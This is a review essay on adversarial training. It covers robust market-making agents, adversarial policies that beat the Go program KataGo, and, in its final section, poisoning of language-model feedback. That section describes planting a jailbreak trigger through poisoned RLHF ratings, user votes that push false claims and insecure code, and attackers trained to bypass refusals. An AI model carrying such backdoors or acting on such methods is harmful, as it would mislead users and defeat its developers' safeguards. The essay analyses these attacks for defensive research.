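Spooner and Savani applied this idea to the market described by Avellaneda and Stoikov. A session lasts 200 steps. At each step the market maker quotes a bid and an ask for one share, and the adversary sets three properties of the market:

- The drift, b, is the average movement of the mid-price. It can be anything from −5 to 5 per session.
- The arrival rate, A, is how many orders per session would reach a quote placed exactly at the mid-price. It ranges from 105 to 175 on each side.
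- The depth parameter, k, is the one in the Avellaneda–Stoikov rule and ranges from 1.125 to 1.875. A quote 1.00 from the mid-price attracts 32% of the orders at the lowest k and 15% at the highest.

The mid-price also has random movements that the adversary can't control. Both players see the time and the market maker's inventory, and the game is zero-sum. Spooner and Savani trained the two players at the same time instead of in turns, over a million sessions.

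They describe the adversary as a stand-in for all other traders who want to profit at the market maker's expense. The abstract of an earlier version, *Robust Trading via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes the aim as resisting price manipulation. Unlike a real manipulator, though, this adversary pays nothing to move the price.

### Solving a single step

Spooner and Savani first analysed a game with only one step. Let b now be the average price change during that step, A the arrival rate per step, and H the market maker's inventory. If the market maker bids x below the mid-price and asks y above it, its expected profit is

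profit = A e^(−kx) × (x + b) + A e^(−ky) × (y − b) + bH

The first term is the expected number of purchases times the profit on each. A share bought x below the mid-price gains x immediately and b from the drift. A share sold earns y, but the market maker misses out on b. The last term is the change in value of the shares it already holds.

The slope of the profit with respect to x is

A e^(−kx) × [1 − k(x + b)]

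which is zero when x + b = 1/k. The same calculation for the ask gives y − b = 1/k. The best quotes are therefore

bid offset = 1/k − b

ask offset = 1/k + b

These place the bid and the ask at equal distances from the price expected at the end of the step. (The paper prints the signs the other way round, which contradicts its own profit formula.)

Raising the drift b slightly changes the market maker's profit in proportion to the inventory it expects to hold at the end of the step, which is H plus expected purchases minus expected sales. If this expected inventory is positive, the adversary pushes the price down as hard as the rules allow, and if it is negative, the adversary pushes the price up. Few trades happen in one step, so in practice the adversary always moves the price against the current inventory. With no inventory, only zero drift is stable. If the adversary pushed the price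 down, the market maker would lower its quotes and expect to sell more than it bought, and the adversary would then do better by pushing the price up.

A drift of 5 per session is 0.025 per step. Suppose the mid-price is 100, k is 1.5 and the market maker holds ten shares. If the adversary sets b to −0.025, the market maker bids 99.31 and asks 100.64 instead of 99.33 and 100.67. This skew would be the same if it held one share or fifty. The drift costs it 0.25 on its ten shares in that step, and it can't avoid the loss because it already owns them.

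In a longer game, the market maker can avoid most of the loss by selling sooner. Buying a share 0.67 below the mid-price earns it 0.67, but the drift erases this gain if the market maker holds the share for 27 steps. The market maker therefore has a reason to skew its quotes much more strongly, which it lacks in the one-step game, although the adversary's best strategy is the same in both.

### Results of the full game

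Spooner and Savani compared agents trained in three kinds of market. In the fixed market, drift is always zero, A is 140 and k is 1.5. In the random market, each session uses new values of these parameters, drawn from the ranges available to the adversary. In the strategic market, the adversary chooses the values at every step. They tested every agent in the fixed market for 100,000 sessions. The Sharpe ratio here is average final wealth divided by its standard deviation.

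| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of final inventory | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 | 1.42 |
| Random market | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 | 1.36 |
| Adversary controls only A | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 | 1.46 |
| Adversary controls only k | 66.9 | 12.7 | 5.27 | 7.92 | 1.45 |
| Adversary controls only drift | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 | 1.43 |
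| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 | 1.44 |

Training against the full adversary cut the standard deviation of wealth by almost half and reduced average wealth by less than 3%. The market maker achieved this by learning to hold less inventory, and the spread it charged customers hardly changed. By a rough calculation, a market maker with these quotes trades about 95 times per session and earns about 0.72 each time. At that rate, chance variation in the number of trades would by itself produce a standard deviation of six or seven, so very little inventory risk was left.

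#### Why control of drift mattered

These agents were trained only to maximise average profit, so they had no reason to avoid risk that left the average unchanged. In the fixed market, the price is as likely to rise as to fall, so holding inventory costs nothing on average. The random market has drift, but the agent can't observe its direction, and it averages zero over many sessions. Only the strategic adversary moves the price against whatever the agent is holding, so inventory loses money on average and the agent learns to avoid it.

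An adversary that controls only A or k can't do this. It learned to keep orders away from the market maker by choosing the lowest A or the highest k, which makes trading less profitable but doesn't make holding inventory more expensive. In the one-step game, A doesn't affect the market maker's optimal quotes. The agents trained against these adversaries held as much inventory as the one trained in the fixed market, and their Sharpe ratios were slightly lower.

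Spooner and Savani thought that an adversary controlling drift, A and k might find more elaborate attacks, such as building up the market maker's inventory before moving the price. But giving the adversary control of A and k as well as drift raised the Sharpe ratio only from 9.51 to 9.78.

### An inventory penalty does nearly as well

Developers can discourage holding inventory more simply by subtracting a penalty of ζH² from the reward at every step. With ζ = 0.01 and no adversary, an agent trained in the fixed market reached a Sharpe ratio of 9.36. This improvement was 90% as large as the one the full adversary produced.

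The two methods work similarly because each charges the agent for every step in which it holds inventory. The adversary's drift costs 0.025 per share, while the penalty grows with the square of the inventory:

| Inventory | Cost per step from drift | Cost per step from penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 2.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The agent with the penalty had a wider average spread, 1.60, and a lower average wealth, 63.4. A penalty a tenth as large gave a spread of 1.44 and a wealth of 66.1, but a lower Sharpe ratio, 8.94. Adversarial training therefore offered a somewhat better combination of risk and spread. It also spares the developer from choosing ζ, but the developer still has to limit how fast the adversary can move the price. Choosing that limit is much like choosing ζ, because doubling it would double the cost of holding each share.

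Combining the two methods helped only when the penalty was small. With ζ = 0.001, the agent trained against the full adversary had a Sharpe ratio of 9.85, the highest in the study. With ζ = 0.01, the ratios were 9.36 after fixed training, 9.54 after random training and 9.43 after adversarial training. Random training therefore did best at ζ = 0.01, although Spooner and Savani write that adversarial training did best with every penalty.

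Better performance in unfamiliar markets would be a stronger argument for training against an adversary. When the researchers moved the agents trained in the fixed market to random ones, average wealth stayed the same but its variance rose by 98%. For agents trained in random markets, it rose by 86%. The researchers report that the agent trained against the drift adversary also did best in random markets and against an adversary.

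They also looked for signs of an equilibrium by freezing each player in turn and training the other again. Neither changed its policy, which suggests that neither could gain much by changing, at least in ways the same learning method could find.

### Market makers that can decline to quote

Real market makers don't have to quote all the time. The London Stock Exchange requires registered market makers to quote for at least 90% of continuous trading during a mandatory period, and a Deutsche Börse rule requires 50% of daily trading hours on a monthly average. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) asked whether an agent could use this freedom to avoid risk.

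They first repeated the 2020 experiment with a different learning algorithm. They trained the adversary, froze it, and trained the market maker against it. Next they trained a second program that decided at each step whether to use the market maker's quotes. One version could show both quotes or neither, and another could also show just the bid or just the ask.

Letting the agent choose when to quote barely improved its performance. After training against the full adversary, without an inventory penalty, the Sharpe ratio was 16.54 for the agent that always quoted, 16.61 for the agent with two choices and 16.64 for the agent with four. Every agent in the study showed both quotes at least 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trained quotes already controlled the risk, and that trading one share at a time posed little risk. The agent that always quoted could also nearly withdraw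 a quote by placing it 3.00 from the mid-price, where orders arrive at about 1% of the rate at the mid-price.

The repeat of the original experiment is more informative. The table compares its Sharpe ratios with those from 2020 and from a later study by the same team.

| Training | 2020 | 2023 | 2024, clustered orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 5.57 | 5.93 | 0.67 |
| Random market | 5.65 | 14.79 | 0.79 |
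| Adversary controls only A | 5.11 | 13.35 | 0.81 |
| Adversary controls only k | 5.27 | 13.39 | 0.77 |
| Adversary controls only drift | 9.51 | 15.01 | 0.83 |
| Adversary controls all three | 9.78 | 16.54 | 1.04 |
| Fixed market with the best inventory penalty | 9.36 | 14.56 | 0.94 |

In all three studies, the full adversary gave the best result among the agents without a penalty. An inventory penalty alone again produced most of the improvement, about 81% in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

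But in the 2023 experiment, random training and control of A or k alone also more than doubled the Sharpe ratio, which the argument about drift can't explain. If an adversary that controls only A always chooses the lowest value, it creates a quieter version of the fixed market, and it is hard to see why practice there would help so much. Luck in training may be part of the reason. The reported standard deviations come from repeated tests of trained agents, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs. The 2020 explanation still makes sense, but this experiment doesn't confirm that drift is the only control that matters.

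### Orders that arrive in clusters

In the 2020 model, a trade has no effect on when the next order arrives, but real orders tend to come in bursts. *ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2024) represents these bursts with a Hawkes process, in which each trade temporarily raises the arrival rate.

Training against the full adversary again gave the highest Sharpe ratio for agents that always quoted, followed by random and then fixed training. This held for all seven combinations of penalties that Wang and colleagues tried, including no penalty. The agents earned much less than before, an average of 3.86 after training against the full adversary without a penalty. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker performance mainly to the difficulty of trading in bursts. A simpler reason is that they had set the normal arrival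 rate to 10 instead of 140, so there was far less trade to profit from.

They also report that agents trained at a volatility of 2 performed just as well at a volatility of 200. This is hard to believe, because at a volatility of 200, holding a single share for a whole session would give a market maker's wealth a standard deviation of 200. The agent trained in the fixed market typically ended with one or two shares, yet the reported standard deviation of its wealth was 3.29 at both levels of volatility. The test market probably never used the higher volatility, so this result is not evidence that the agents can handle turbulent prices.

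### Price impact and memory

In September 2026, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, added clustered orders and price impact to the adversary's controls. Price impact means that the mid-price falls by some amount ξ after the market maker buys a share and rises by ξ after it sells one. Each trade therefore loses ξ straight away, and the best one-step offsets become

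bid offset = 1/k − b + ξ

ask offset = 1/k + b + ξ

The spread widens by 2ξ to cover the loss, much as it covers losses to informed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

Yang and Xu also gave their market maker an LSTM, a neural network that processes observations in order and keeps a memory of them. All their agents received the last 40 observations of time and inventory, but the others had no such memory. They compared the new agent with fixed training, random training and their own version of the 2020 method in 19 test markets. Their main measure was the average result in the worst 10% of sessions, which suits a method designed for bad conditions better than the Sharpe ratio does.

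| Test market | Fixed training | Random training | Older adversarial method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.89 | 9.37 | 8.17 | 14.63 |
| Upward drift | −1.63 | 2.64 | 5.67 | 15.20 |
| Downward drift | 8.97 | 15.25 | 10.72 | 14.19 |
| Clustered orders | 7.42 | 15.25 | 15.15 | 24.49 |
| Strong price impact | 1.16 | 4.88 | 5.91 | 10.03 |
| Extreme upward market | −4.94 | −1.42 | 4.47 | 10.72 |
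| Extreme downward market | 13.80 | 21.88 | 18.62 | 26.42 |

The extreme markets combine strong drift with clustered orders and strong price impact.

#### Why the older method trailed random training

The older method beat random training in only nine of the 19 markets. Yang and Xu attribute its failures to clustered orders, to drift combined with rapid trading, and to unusual levels of liquidity. The full results suggest a simpler explanation based on the direction of drift and the presence of price impact. The older method did better in all six rising markets and worse in all five falling ones. Among the eight markets without drift, it did better in the three with price impact and worse in the other five.

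The direction of the price matters because the agents trained in random markets tended to sell more than they bought. They ended sessions about 1.5 shares short on average, while the agents trained with the older adversarial method ended about half a share short. A short position gains when the price falls and loses when it rises. Adding upward drift to the standard market lowered the average wealth of the agents trained in random markets from 20.9 to 15.3, and adding downward drift raised it to 27.3. For the agents trained with the older adversarial method, upward drift lowered average wealth from 19.8 to 17.6, and downward drift raised it to 22.2. The older method therefore reduced exposure to drift, but this looks like a disadvantage in any market where the other agents' bias toward selling happened to be profitable.

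Yang and Xu's version of the older method also lacks the feature that made the original effective, an adversary that sets the market's conditions at every step. Spooner and Savani's adversary can therefore turn the drift against shares the market maker has just bought. Yang and Xu's sets the conditions only once, at the start of a session, so it can exploit only a habit, such as usually ending up short. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the 2020 method would perform against random training.

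All the agents also performed poorly compared with those in the earlier work. Yang and Xu's standard market has the same settings as Spooner and Savani's fixed market, where agents without penalties earned between 65 and 67. In Yang and Xu's tests, the new method averaged 27.0 and the others between 15.0 and 20.9. Yang and Xu trained their agents for 800,000 steps, or 4,000 full sessions, while Spooner and Savani used a million sessions in 2020, though many of those were shorter. The differences between Yang and Xu's agents may partly reflect how quickly each learned to set ordinary quotes.

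#### The adversary or the memory

The new method beat the older one in all 19 markets and random training in 18. Yang and Xu credit the memory network, which they say helps the agent recognise whether a burst of orders is growing or fading. But each of their agents had either both the memory and the stronger adversary or neither, so even the full results can't show which one was responsible.

The results cast doubt on the explanation about bursts. In the standard market, orders don't cluster, so there are no bursts to recognise, but the new method still scored 14.63 to the older method's 8.17. The new method lost only in the market with downward drift. Yang and Xu attribute that loss to the absence of clustering and price impact, but six other markets also had neither, and the new method beat random training in all of them. A better explanation is that the randomly trained agents' short positions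 made money as the price fell. Agents trained with the new method ended only about 0.15 shares short on average, and drift in either direction barely changed their average wealth.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) makes the missing comparison for simulated robots, using an adversary that distorts what the robot observes. The table shows a hopping robot's reward under the strongest attack.

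| | Trained without an adversary | Trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 636 | 976 |
| Memory | 784 | 1,224 |

Adversarial training helped more than memory did, and combining them worked best. When the robot was not under attack, adversarial training without memory lowered its average reward from 3,167 to 2,559, while the combination raised it to 3,487. Both parts of Yang and Xu's method may therefore have contributed. But memory may have been less useful to their market makers than to the robot, because the market makers always saw their true inventory, while a robot that receives false observations can use memory to check them against earlier ones.

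## Where the protection of adversarial training ends

A developer who trains a market maker against an adversary hopes that it will then hold up against real counterparties. This hope rests on four premises:

1. The training adversary can do everything that real opponents can do.
2. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium.
3. Doing well in the worst case is the right aim.
4. The agent in use is the one that the developer tested.

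If all four are true and the game is zero-sum, no opponent can push the agent's average result much below the value of the game.

### What the market adversary cannot do

Spooner and Savani's adversary is in some ways stronger than any real trader, because it sees the market maker's inventory and moves the price for free. But it can only set three market parameters within fixed ranges. It has no private information, places no orders and has no capital to lose.

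Real counterparties do much that this adversary does not. News that moves the price by 1.00 at once does as much damage as 40 steps of the strongest drift, and the market maker has no chance to sell its shares during the move. The market maker observes only the time and its own inventory, so false orders can't mislead it. If a developer let it see the order book, it could learn to rely on signals that this adversary never falsifies.

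*A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* describes a later adversary, by Gašperov and Kostanjčar, that displaces the market maker's quotes. It doesn't trade either. A more realistic adversary would have to trade, pay the spread and make a profit. Byrd's learning spoofer did this, but the traders it exploited followed fixed rules, so they didn't learn from being exploited.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

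In the board game Go, a training opponent can make every move that a real opponent can. The game is also zero-sum, and the best programs play far better than people. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) argues that Go should therefore be one of the easiest settings in which to make an agent robust.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of this work, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and KataGo is superhuman at well below 4,096 visits. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

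Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether KataGo had come close to this. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary only in games against it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the network's weights. The adversary began against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

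The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

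So the researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a deeper flaw. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move and 72% with ten million, a search that takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

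The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot while giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to the Korean newspaper report *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). Shin used ordinary play and received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

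### Attempts to train the weakness away

Tseng and colleagues studied three defences:

- From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- The researchers ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the result.
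- They built a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use. Convolutional networks tend to learn local patterns, and a ring can cover much of the board.

The table shows how often the adversary won.

| Program attacked | Earlier attack | New attack, 4,096 visits | New attack, more search |
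|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | – | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023, attack positions | 0% (32 visits) | 47% | 18% (100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023, attack positions | 0% | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024, attack positions | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |
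| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | – | 78% (65,536 visits) |

Every defence nearly stopped the earlier attack but failed against an adversary trained afterwards. The new attacks were mostly variations on the ring. A human finds them all equally easy to stop, by capturing the small group inside the ring first, but KataGo did not learn this general lesson from the examples.

KataGo's developer gave a likely reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work. Rings differ in size, in the shape of the group inside and in how many moves each side needs to capture the other, so the number of combinations is huge. Such positions seldom occur in self-play, so many flaws remain, and each adversary stops searching after it finds one or two.

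One new attack, which did not involve rings, got the December 2023 network to give away two stones where a rule against repeating board positions stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developer suspects that the network had learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters.

A more recent design, from Ju, Wu and colleagues' *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), mixed transformer and convolutional layers and cut the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. But the test used the original adversary, starting from 24 recorded positions with a ring already in place, so it doesn't show how the design would fare against a new adversary. In the table above, the same kind of test gave success rates between 0% and 3% against programs that a new adversary then beat regularly.

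### When a search for weaknesses finds nothing

Spooner and Savani's evidence for an equilibrium is that neither player changed its policy when retrained. A trained opponent can prove that an agent is exploitable by beating it, but if the opponent fails, either the agent is sound or the search for a winning strategy was too weak.

Several of Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds are clear cases of a weak search for attacks. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained on, except when those versions used very little search. Someone who had stopped after round eight could reasonably have concluded that the defence was working. But the researchers trained the ninth adversary for longer, and it beat its own target and all the earlier versions, even at 4,096 visits.

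They also trained two adversaries against the final version without using the earlier rounds. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. The ninth adversary won 59% at high levels of search, where the results of these two alone would make the final version seem nearly safe.

Progress was also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for the equivalent of several hundred days of training on one graphics processor, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Another adversary, which started as a copy of KataGo, made no progress in 50 million training steps. The starting point therefore matters, and a test that only continues training the existing adversary may miss attacks very different from its current play.

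Spooner and Savani's result deserves more trust than a failed attack on KataGo would. Their players observe only two numbers, and the adversary's learned policy matches the one Spooner and Savani derived mathematically for a single step. Adding an order book, other traders and a memory would make the game much harder to search. A developer could then start several adversaries from different points, or use other search methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations where an agent fails, with no need to train an opponent.

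### The price of caution

A perfect Go player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so Go has no built-in conflict between the two. But training was limited, and after the nine rounds KataGo lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it had started from. Tseng and colleagues had accepted the risk of weakening it by devoting 18% of training games to the adversary.

A cautious market maker loses trade. Suppose it wants to protect itself against customers who know that the price is about to move by 2.00. It can't lose to them if it quotes 2.00 from the mid-price. But in the Avellaneda–Stoikov market with k = 1.5, the most profitable distance against customers who know nothing is 0.67. Moving from 0.67 to 2.00 cuts the number of trades with those customers by 86% and the profit from them by 59%.

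At a distance of 0.67, the market maker earns 0.67 from each uninformed customer and loses 1.33 to each informed one. The wider quotes earn more than the closer ones only if informed customers make up more than about 23% of the trades at the closer quotes. An adversary that always sends the worst customer would teach the market maker to quote widely even if such customers were rare.

Adversarial training reduced the average wealth of Spooner and Savani's market maker by less than 3%, but that figure depends on the ranges they allowed. They also suspect that combining an adversary with an inventory penalty can produce strategies that avoid trading altogether, which they call "a frequent problem in this domain".

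Outside zero-sum games, a worst-case opponent may not resemble any real one. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient (2025)* describes a game in which players score by collecting coins. An adversary trained only to lower its partner's score stopped collecting coins, and every partner scored zero, however well it played. The paper's method limits the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with some partner. This exposed real weaknesses. For example, one player expected others always to move around it clockwise.

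The market adversaries that learned to keep orders away from the market maker had a similar fault, because a real counterparty would earn nothing by doing this. Rewarding adversaries for their own profit would be better, because the market maker would then learn to resist attacks that real counterparties have a reason to carry out.

### Changes after the test

Wang and colleagues' attack, like any test of a fixed policy, assumes a frozen opponent. KataGo's weaknesses changed as it trained. An adversary that beat the June 2022 network also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but did much worse against an even earlier one. An attack on the earliest version did not work well on the later ones.

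An agent that keeps learning after release may therefore lose old weaknesses, gain new ones and forget its defences. Tseng and colleagues think that KataGo kept resisting earlier attacks partly because its training data still included the games from every previous round. A deployed agent that learns only from recent trades would not have earlier attacks in its training data. In a market without drift, further learning would also remove a market maker's reason to hold so little inventory.

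Continued learning could also be a defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still looking for a weakness, so that an attack developed on an old copy might fail on the current one. But an opponent can then influence the updates, and testing the policy on release day reveals little about how the program will respond to that influence. The developer would have to test the whole learning process against an opponent that plans ahead, unless the learning rule is non-manipulable and its assumptions hold.

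### How much the defences cost an attacker

The best counterargument is that an incomplete defence can still be useful. If adversarial training makes attacks take more effort than the gains justify, most opponents will not attempt them.

Tseng and colleagues' figures give this reply some support. The table shows the compute each attack used, in GPU-days, including the compute for any earlier adversaries it built on.

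| Target | Added cost of this attack | Total cost | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 2,223 | 2,223 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 3,378 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 3,671 | 75% |
| Nine rounds, ninth adversary | 1,005 | 7,337 | 59% |
| Nine rounds, attacker without the earlier rounds | 1,237 | 1,401 | 4% |

Trained from scratch, the successful attack on the version of KataGo with nine rounds of adversarial training took more than three times as much compute as the original attack and won less often. An outsider who used 1,401 GPU-days had almost no success against deep search. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical.

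The trend across KataGo's official versions does not support that hope. The May 2024 network had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, yet anyone who already had the 2023 attack could adapt it with 293 GPU-days of compute, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network. Tseng and colleagues think the December 2023 attack took more compute only because it was trained inefficiently. The compute figures for the attacks are upper limits, since a better method might find the same attack with less.

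Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, so finding a new attack took about 18 times as much compute as fixing a known one. But a defender who wants to fix attacks before anyone uses them has to find them first, and so needs most of the adversaries' compute as well.

An attack also takes little effort to reuse. A human expert repeated several of the new attacks without computer help. One attack on a widely used program works on every copy until its owners update it.

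Language models show a similar partial benefit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games (2025)* trained a model to refuse harmful requests while a second model learned to get around the refusals. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. PAIR, TAP and GCG are standard attack methods that adjust their wording to the target model.

| Attack method | Original model | After training |
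|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 25.3 |
| The attacker from training | 55.6 | 11.3 |

This would deter someone who needs one particular answer more than someone who can try hundreds of requests and profit from any success. The test also did not include an attacker newly trained against the finished model, and every defended version of KataGo failed against that kind of attacker.

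In a market, practising an attack takes money as well as computing time. Wang and colleagues' adversary could play as many games as it liked against a free copy of KataGo. A trader without a copy of the market maker's program has to practise on the real one, and loses 1.29 per share on each failed round trip against the Avellaneda–Stoikov quotes. Keeping the program private may therefore protect it more than adversarial training does.

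Secrecy also gives limited protection, because similar programs can share a weakness. The cyclic adversary had trained only on KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another Go program. The human expert, who could adapt the adversary's strategy, beat Leela Zero even when it used 100,000 visits per move.

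## AI systems that learn from feedback others control

A market maker learns from trades, and a language model can learn from how people react to its answers. In both cases, some of the people providing the feedback have an interest in what the system learns. A feedback channel is any route by which other people's actions enter an agent's updates. Language-model systems have three main kinds of feedback channel.

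| Feedback channel | Who supplies the signal | How fast it acts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons of answers | Paid raters and ordinary users | At the next training update, often weeks or months later | Everyone who uses the updated model |
| Behaviour, such as keeping or undoing an edit | Users, mostly without meaning to | Within hours in the fastest systems | Everyone who uses the updated model |
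| Stored memory | The user, or anyone whose text the system reads | From the next conversation or sooner | Usually one user, but every customer if they share one agent |

Training on ratings and behaviour changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A system with memory can also save notes and later put them back into the model's context, so a note can affect its answers for months without changing the weights.

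### How ratings train a model

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, a second network that scores answers so as to predict those choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

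If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores a and b, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

probability of choosing A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose 60 of 100 honest raters prefer A. In the best-fitting scores, A is then ahead of B by ln(60/40), or 0.41. Thirty false votes for B make the count 60 to 70, which puts B ahead by 0.15. If only three honest people had rated the pair and two preferred A, two false votes would have put B ahead. A real reward model also generalises between similar prompts, so votes on one question can affect the answers to others.

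### False ratings in the training data

An early experiment found that false ratings easily corrupt the reward model but less easily corrupt the language model trained with it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater trying to plant a secret trigger word that would make a model answer harmful requests. The rater added the word to some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better.

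False ratings on 0.5% of the data, about 200 conversations, were enough to damage the reward model. When the trigger was present, it scored the safe answer higher in only 44% of answer pairs, down from 75%. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger did not fall even when 10% of the data had false ratings, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

To change the final language model, the rater had to falsify about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations. The rater could neither write nor rate the model's answers during the reinforcement-learning step. Less falsified data was enough when the attack targeted a single harmful topic or when training made more passes over the data.

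#### One user's votes

An ordinary user has less power than a paid rater, because the user can vote only on answers the model gives. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could still change a model for everyone. The simulated attacker wrote prompts that the model sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely, then voted for the false answers. The researchers mixed 200 of these votes with 1,800 ordinary ratings and used them to train a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

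In one test, the attacker promoted a false claim about an invented animal. Before the attack, the model chose the false claim over the correct answer in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After the attack, the model chose the claim in 51% or 65% of questions, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The most worrying result suggests that one user's false votes could sway a model even among the many votes companies collect. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 votes for false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. They suggest that the number of false votes matters more than their share. The false votes all push the model the same way on the same question, while the honest ones are mostly about something else and do not counteract them.

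The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing from two. It went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news when up to 40% of the votes were false, in sets of up to 5,000. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were false, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, and the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model already knew how to write such code and only had to come to prefer it.

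The results above come from KTO, which trains on single upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, the researchers report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the KTO effect, but it is several times smaller.

Theory also gives some reason for doubt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preferences to a fixed data set may need a large number of them. The proof may not contradict Hillel and colleagues, since changing one narrow belief should take fewer votes than changing a model's behaviour in general. Rando and Tramèr's result for single topics also suggests this. The experiments make a narrow attack through user votes plausible, but they do not show that it would work on a large commercial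 model whose developer filters the votes.

### Raters who want a different model

Some raters may give false ratings without malice, because they want the model to suit their own tastes better than other people's. Suppose a developer asks five raters how formal a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Four raters want 4 and one wants 5, so honest answers give an average of 4.2. If the fifth rater answers 9 instead, the average rises to the 5 that rater wants.

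In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single strategic rater can make the outcome of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their model, each rater compares examples, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average satisfaction. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The method gives this apparent preference so much weight that the rater gains control over the features that do matter.

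They also prove that removing the incentive to lie has a price. According to a classic theorem about voting, a rule under which nobody ever gains by lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The fixed voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both fixed options may be bad. With ten raters, a method that is completely safe from lying can therefore end up with as little as a tenth of the best possible average satisfaction. (With extra assumptions about the available policies, the researchers construct a method that leaves raters little to gain.)

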